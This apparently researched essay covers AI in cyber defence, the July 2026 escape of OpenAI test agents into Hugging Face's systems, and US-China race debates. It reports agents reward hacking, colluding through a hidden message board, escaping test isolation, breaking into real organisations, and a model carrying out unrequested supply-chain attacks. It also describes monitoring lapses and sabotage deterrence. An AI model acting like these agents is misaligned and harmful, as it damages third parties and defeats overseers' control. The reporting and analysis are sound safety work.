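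The study doesn't support the claim by Horizon3's chief executive that well-placed decoys and a quick response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". It worked like a questionnaire, in which picking a decoy had no consequences and there was little reason to be careful. The models also identified real weaknesses more often than the humans did (78% against 44%), so they may have picked more decoys simply because they marked more of everything. The decoys didn't draw the models away from the real targets, and Horizon3 therefore recommends using them as alarms and warns against relying on them as a distraction.

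Decoys may also lose their value as attackers get used to them. *Rouxii* (2026) compared AI attackers that ran on the same models and differed only in their instructions, and found decoys far less effective against those told about deception. Any attacker can learn about deception from Horizon3's marketing.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes more realistic tests, though Tracebit sells decoys too. In October it ran seven models in a cloud system for up to two hours at a time. With ordinary alarms in place, the models achieved at least one of their goals in 70 of 71 runs. When Tracebit added nine kinds of trap, the models did so in 13 of 70. Booz Allen, a consultancy that also sells such defences, reported a reduction of more than 95% in its own tests.

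Astra had eight of those 13 successes, in only ten runs. The traps slowed it from an average of 9 minutes to 81 and roughly quadrupled the cost of each run, but they usually didn't stop it. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Horizon3 found no such pattern, but it hadn't tested Astra. Decoys therefore look like a very good defence against the models most criminals can get today and a weaker one against the best models. The extra hour is still valuable if an alarm has already gone off and somebody is ready to cut the intruder's access.

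### A weaker model on the defending side

If attacks take hours or minutes, software will have to do some of the responding. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how strong that software must be. It tested AI defenders in simulated networks that an AI was attacking, and compared the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender with alias2-mini, a small model that a company can run on its own computers.

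The small model was a very poor attacker. On one set of networks, it captured none of the flags, the markers that show an intruder has reached a machine. But when defending the same networks, it kept the attacker from the flags as well as Opus 4.6 did. It finished its first round of protective work in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus took 4 to 15. It also defended a simulated military intelligence network as well as Opus did, though protections already in place accounted for much of that result.

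It failed on a more complicated company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, but it didn't replace the passwords and keys the attacker could use, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Opus cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

These results suggest that a weaker defender can win when the job is mostly to apply known precautions quickly, because it has full access to machines that the attacker must break into. It is more likely to lose when it has to judge what a clever intruder will do next. The results call for some caution because several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the small model, and the number of networks was small. The defender's failure is the more believable result because the company had no incentive to find it.

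*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested defensive AI agents that could take only the actions on a fixed list, such as blocking a network connection. The software rejected any report in the wrong format. The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 runs. Four of the five failures happened because an agent produced an invalid report, and in the fifth the agent decided to do nothing. The attack followed a script, so the trial didn't test how the agents would cope with an inventive opponent. But the results show that a defending agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's strength.

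Fixed limits on an agent also reduce the harm it can do to its owner. The lockout that alias2-mini caused was a small example of the mistakes Chismon feared from defensive AI.

Recovery, the last of the five tasks, depends least on having a strong model. After the October attack, ConnectWise suspended several products and restored its backup service in stages. It found no sign that the attackers had touched customers' stored backups, which it kept encrypted and isolated. A backup that an intruder can't reach is useful whatever model the intruder has. Finding everything the intruder left behind is harder. Huntress saw one attacker plant new credentials that would not expire until 2028, so each customer had to search its own system. An AI model could speed up that search, but access to the customer's records matters more than whether the model is as strong as the attacker's.

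### Testing a network and running its defence

A company can use a strong model to attack its own network, list the routes the model finds and close them. It can then run its daily defence with access controls, alarms and a cheaper model. AISI has done something like the first part, using frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. It got the most useful results from the methods that took the most human effort. In October the British government said that two trials with frontier AI had helped it find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

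Testing needs the strongest model because a weaker one can give false reassurance, as Sol would have done on Zero Energy. But a company needs that model only occasionally, and a typical run costs $168, which most companies could afford. They would also need permission to use the model with fewer safeguards, plus people who can act on what it finds. Wide and early access for trusted testers would therefore meet most of the need. OpenAI began by giving access to a small group.

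This gives some support to outmatching, but less than its advocates usually claim. Defenders need a model as strong as Astra to test their networks because attackers may soon have one, and the first such model they would have to fear is Astra itself, which OpenAI built. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months. Microsoft estimates a seven-month gap for organising complex attacks. Counting from September 2026, these estimates suggest that open-weight models will catch up between January and April 2027. If OpenAI had held back, another developer would probably have reached the same level, since OpenAI itself nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, but defenders might have had somewhat longer to prepare.

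Defenders also have to test again with each new generation of models. The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A company that closes every route Astra can find is well protected against attackers using Astra, but it can't know what Astra's successor would find until somebody builds that model and tries it. The ordinary measures stay useful for longer. Taking a system off the internet makes it harder for every later model to reach, including models nobody has tested yet.

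## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by a developer's own agents

Defenders who rely on a model as strong as the attackers' assume it will stay on their side. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

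### The test and the message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a flag from inside the target. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and turns some off during the test so that they don't hide what the model can do.

In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model it had never intended to release. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and work with other agents.

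Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published a more detailed account of the agents' behaviour the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They mostly discussed tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

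The agents soon divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some recruited agents that were running out of time, persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the rest useful information.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The attack began the next day, and about 700 agents joined it. Within 13 hours of first running code on one of Hugging Face's systems, they had administrator-level control in several parts of its network. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and put part of that data in public places.

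### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Wijk and colleagues agreed that the agents were cheating, but thought they broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check.

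This second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. The evidence for it comes from the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined because it would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

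The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying largely on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They could not question the research model. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although the three investigators said they would have disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is probably the question that matters most.

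Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That is reassuring about OpenAI but less so about AI agents as defenders, because an agent can do damage without being hostile to its owner. For example, if a company rewards an agent for keeping security alerts down, the agent may switch off the alarms.

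OpenAI traced part of the problem to training, where agents had sometimes been rewarded for exploiting their surroundings, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Isolating the test better might have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the model's tendency to exploit its surroundings.

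### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents set up the message board they used for the attack.

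OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its incident leaders had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

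On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alarm that finally led the company to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face. One of the models involved that day came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, exchanged information with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attackers. OpenAI told the public the next day.

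The incident weakens the claim that a careful builder adds more safety than danger. OpenAI had working monitoring, people who investigated the alarms and a test environment meant to isolate the agents. Yet it did not understand what was happening until after a victim's disclosure and an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### What Hugging Face used to respond

AI helped Hugging Face detect and understand the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts through security signals flagged the break-in. To make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's.

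Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Safeguards on commercial models had therefore hindered the investigation, but not the detection of the attack. Hugging Face said this was no argument against such safeguards. It advised other companies to have a capable model they could run themselves ready before an attack.

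The defenders thus made good use of a model that was probably weaker than the ones attacking them. But the attackers were already deep inside the network, so this doesn't show that the model could have kept them out. It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

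Much of the repair was ordinary security work. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which was sensible because the attack ran over a weekend.

### Other breaches during tests

Models from developers other than OpenAI did this too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of them had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

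OpenAI also described incidents at two outside organisations that were evaluating its models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to make its tests realistic, while a configuration mistake at the security firm Irregular let them reach the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Many of those cases may have been minor, but with so many, it is hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

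AISI also reported, on 28 September, that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a service that they trust. The tests were simulated, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do the same.

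Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. Some of that increase may reflect skill rather than a greater tendency to exceed instructions, because AISI counted completed attacks and Astra is much better at completing them. The distinction would matter little to the people attacked. A developer that builds a stronger model to defend against attackers may also be building one that causes more damage when it exceeds its instructions.

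### Did the tests create the danger or reveal it?

One interpretation is that tests meant to measure a danger produced it. OpenAI trained a model to be unusually persistent, removed safeguards, gave it tasks that may have been impossible and let it work for a very long time. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but OpenAI chose the other conditions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the incident the latest sign that models can be a serious risk even during defensive testing.

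Criminals may also have learned from the attack that groups of attacking agents can work, though they might have thought of using them anyway. OpenAI expects criminals to refine such groups and use them on purpose.

The other reading is that the tests did limited damage and exposed a danger that would have surfaced later. The agents had begun communicating in unauthorised ways during training in May, well before this test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

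Some evidence also suggests that using a model reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described another model, built for long tasks, that failed in new ways when employees began using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

It is less certain whether the danger would have surfaced among customers. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than a hundredfold. That may not be enough for a product with many users. If 3% of agents misbehaved in a test, a hundredfold cut would still leave 300 in every million.

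The second reading is a good argument for testing. It doesn't justify continuing after the alarms in June and July, and it supports building such models only if somebody else would have built them anyway. The breaches at other developers make that quite likely. If so, it was better to learn about the problem from a break-in at Hugging Face than from one at a hospital, but the developers were all creating the danger they were learning to contain.

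### The pauses, and what ended them

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In August it announced that it had also paused some other training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

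As a condition of restarting, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra or cyber models, and many jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to the new environments. It also expanded its monitoring and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were to pause the work. That rule would have made it much harder to let the run continue after it set off the alarm on 27 June.

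These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to look for ways out of the research environment. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. It also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, having them practise on stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live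 internet*.

OpenAI said its agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is good evidence that strong models help to test defences against strong models, but it comes from a company checking its own work. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, a day after METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

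OpenAI showed more restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it shelved the planned October release because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company competing with Anthropic for business customers, but it lasted less than two months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted.

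OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. It was also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Filters can stop a user who asks for an attack, but GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what users had asked for, and correcting that takes better training or monitoring.

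## The United States, China and the case for reaching superintelligence first

A company that shelves a model may lose customers, but governments that hold back worry about the greater danger of a hostile state building superintelligence first. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, but the prospect already shapes American policy towards China.

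In *Situational Awareness*, an online essay series of June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete hard to reach superintelligence first. He feared that it could make a dictatorship permanent. He also thought a lead would make the technology safer, and wrote that the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead "to get safety right" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A country with a year's lead could, for example, pause for six months to work on alignment and still be ahead. Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

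That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The comparison is awkward because Germany had given up on an atomic bomb three years before the Manhattan Project finished one.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes a more cautious case. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

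Anthropic gives several reasons for preferring the first. Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do much of that work instead. The countries that build the best systems will have the most say over the rules for using them. And in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, while governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Only this last reason connects a lead with safety, and it is consistent with the race model in which a leader's precautions grow with its lead.

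Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and the agency is American, so both may be biased, but the gap is too large for bias alone to explain.

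Anthropic mostly asks for limits on China's access to AI technology. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, and action against distillation. It doesn't ask American developers to speed up, and it objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up, though the rival may see little difference between the two. Somebody could therefore accept Anthropic's case for a lead and still reject a Manhattan Project.

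The argument also depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead. After the accidents of that summer, American developers paused some of their work for days or weeks, then resumed competing with one another. A lead over China does little to reduce the pressure to compete, because OpenAI's closest competitor is in the same city. Amodei's September essay can be read as an attempt to use some of the lead for safety, but he needed his competitors to agree and a reluctant government to help.

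### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the advocates' assumptions and argue that they count against racing. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, enough to neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The case for racing depends on both, since coming second would be tolerable if the advantage were not decisive, and governments would have no motive to race if they did not recognise the advantage or put survival first.

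On these assumptions, China would see an American project as the end of its ability to deter an attack. It could try to steal the research, which would shrink the American lead if it succeeded. To win the race, the United States would therefore need security good enough to stop spies, but that security would make China more likely to attack the data centres while it still could. China might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike with conventional weapons, hoping to avoid a wider war.

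Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US project to build superintelligence. China might not foresee superintelligence, but then it would not be racing to build it either. The United States might hide the project, but the size of the data centres and their electricity use would make that hard. Or China might expect to win, but that implies a race so close that neither country would have enough of a lead to take time for safety work.

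They dismiss the first of these rather quickly. A government that ignores superintelligence today could take it seriously in three years, and an American planner might want to be far ahead by then. If China is not racing yet, this may be close to the actual situation. The trap would then close only when Beijing changed its mind, though a conspicuous American project could well cause it to do so.

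If superintelligence would give its makers a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because it could defeat every army. And it would have to improve so quickly that no rival could catch up, which would leave its makers little time to develop and test ways of controlling it.

Even if the system obeyed its makers, a democracy that raced to build it as protection against dictatorship could become a dictatorship itself. A single company, project leader or part of the security services would control the system, and would have an advantage over everyone else in the country as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely.

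### How bad would it be to win?

Advocates of racing often say that the dangers are regrettable but that no country can risk stopping alone. This describes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would, but will race if it expects the other to.

In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, holding back takes very little trust, because a country does better by holding back as long as it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

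But the result depends heavily on the score for winning alone. If that score were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back before holding back itself. If it were 11, the country would race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about this number. The risks of war, lost control and a coup are reasons to set it low, while someone who expects a safe American superintelligence to protect freedom will set it high.

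Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a government could take the danger seriously and race anyway. In it, American leaders are about to build superintelligence and estimate a 10% chance of losing control of it. They estimate a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider as bad as losing control. They build it because going ahead carries the lower risk.

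An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision. The risk of war, which the example leaves out, might also reverse it. If going ahead also carried a 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would be about 23.5%, and holding back would be safer.

Such an agreement needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Arms control often fails here because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying an agreement on superintelligence. Satellites can detect huge data centres, and Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI.

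The second part of this already looks doubtful. Companies sell the most capable models of 2026 to banks and programmers, and nobody has identified the point at which improving such a product becomes building superintelligence. Inspectors could count the chips in a building but might not be able to tell what a training run was for. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would also make control harder.

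### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates think and that winning may bring less benefit. For example, the winner could soon lose its advantage if spies copied its work. If winning does bring less, a Chinese victory is also less frightening, which removes part of the reason for racing.

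The two and Matthew Rendall later grouped the dangers under three headings. The first is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win a race, and an American rush to superintelligence might push China into one it would not otherwise have entered.

The second danger is war. Military AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to let software decide when to launch. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count missiles, so both sides could go into a confrontation expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

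Rendall and colleagues consider the third danger, losing control of the technology, potentially the worst. Racing takes time and money away from safety research, makes developers more secretive, and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this is only expert opinion.

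But they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman about the risk of war. They expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival for running what appear to be harmless computers. The risk would be greater if one side's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

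Katzke and Futerman treat the risk of attack by a rival as a reason not to race. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, want to use the threat of such an attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

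A rival would escalate its attacks in steps, beginning by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or damage the model, then openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and only then consider bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are too exposed to protect. Putting a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

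They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to fail because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject a Manhattan Project, because satellites could easily find it and China would respond before it succeeded. Their plan also includes keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and building up the domestic chip industry.

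The main doubts are whether anyone would carry out the threat and whether it would work. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear that cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Bombing might stop it, but would mean attacking a nuclear power over software. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and is hard to measure, so neither side could be sure which project would provoke the other.

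Secrecy also weakens deterrence, which works only if the other side knows about the threat and believes it. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs often behave unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to make their readiness to attack common knowledge, but this would give up some of the secrecy that makes these attacks less likely to start a war.

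The threat did not visibly restrain American developers in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model was rated High for AI self-improvement, the kind of ability that should worry a rival most.

Both the Manhattan trap and deterrence by sabotage depend on rivals being willing to attack. That willingness makes racing very dangerous, but the threat of attack may keep anyone from racing. If rivals are unwilling to attack, a race carries less risk of war, and only an agreement or self-restraint can stop it.

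### What happens if only one side stops

Most critics of racing want both the United States and China to hold back. The best reply is that the United States controls only its own choice and may hand China the lead if it stops alone. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country that holds back while the other races gets the worst score.

This rejoinder doesn't require China to be racing. If Chinese developers are several months behind and continue at their current pace, an American stop of a year or two could put them ahead. Anthropic's example is that if a Chinese laboratory had developed a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it. An American company developed it first, and the NSA may already be using it, so officials in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington.

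It is uncertain how quickly China would take the lead if the United States stopped. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but have stayed close to American ones by distilling their models and getting round the controls on American chips. Progress that depends on copying would slow once there was nothing new to copy. Anthropic's account therefore gives some reason to think that China would slow too if the United States stopped, which weakens the claim that China will reach superintelligence anyway.

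A country several months ahead could also repeat OpenAI's 11-day pause many times without losing its lead. An open-ended halt could erase that lead, so there is a strong case for making one conditional on what China does.

Some people also use the fear of China to argue for removing safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that a lead gained this way will not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures probably overstate how far China caught up, because scores tend to bunch together once a test becomes easy for all the models.

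Anthropic thinks the American lead can last because of chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Neither view is a strong reason to drop safety rules. If leads vanish within months, the speed gained by dropping the rules is of little use, and if chips protect the lead, the United States has time to test its models.

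The United States can also do useful safety work by itself. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But knowledge that makes an AI model more reliable may also make it more useful, so a government would have to be more careful about what it shared.

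### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. China is clearly competing with the United States in AI, but it is less clear that it has this goal.

Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, according to Anthropic. But its main chip programmes began years before the American export controls, and they are better evidence that it wants self-sufficiency than that it plans to build superintelligence. China's chip shortage also limits how fast it could develop advanced AI. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China.

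The Chinese government puts a lot of weight on using AI throughout the economy, which its AI+ Initiative promotes. It is also interested in AI for robots and other machines. The Chinese army is buying AI too, including DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. These purchases are a real military threat, but they don't show that the army expects a machine that will end all military competition.

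Rendall and colleagues observe that the competition lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected those models to lead to world domination. But this evidence may be weakening. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private.

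The companies' own statements show that they want to keep up. Executives have complained about the shortage of computing power, and one at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". A business that sells AI would say this whether or not its government wanted superintelligence. However, Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

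American AI releases have caused alarm in China. After Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. An analyst who feels that way will probably recommend that China build a comparable system. But this alarm is compatible with diplomacy, and the month after Mythos Preview appeared, China's government agreed to talk to the United States about AI.

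Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, takes the most sceptical view in *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation and government support. They have an obvious motive to exaggerate the threat, but it could still be real, and some of them probably believe what they say.

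The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. He would presumably be more reluctant to allow such sales if he expected superintelligence to decide the fate of the world.

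On balance, the public evidence shows a Chinese effort to stay close behind the United States in AI and to use it widely, but no national sprint to superintelligence. Public evidence can miss a secret programme, as it did with the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A large AI project would be harder to hide, and China's shortage of chips makes a second, secret one less likely. But if the Chinese government decided to race, it might start with the companies and data centres China already has, so outsiders might not notice for some time.

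### Talks in a year of competition

In July 2026 employees of AI companies, including researchers at OpenAI, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". At least some of the people who would have to build superintelligence evidently did not want to build it as fast as possible. When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, Trump was not persuaded and answered that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would stay ahead.

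Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had already agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep such models away from "non-state actors". In September the two sides scheduled the next talks for November.

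The two governments did not entirely agree on what to call the dialogue. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and said that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, so the American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. It isn't evidence that either government is planning for a machine that could outwit humanity.

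The White House announced the incident channel without a starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into systems in either country. OpenAI's agents have already reached systems abroad. Australia said one of them breached a government health data portal.

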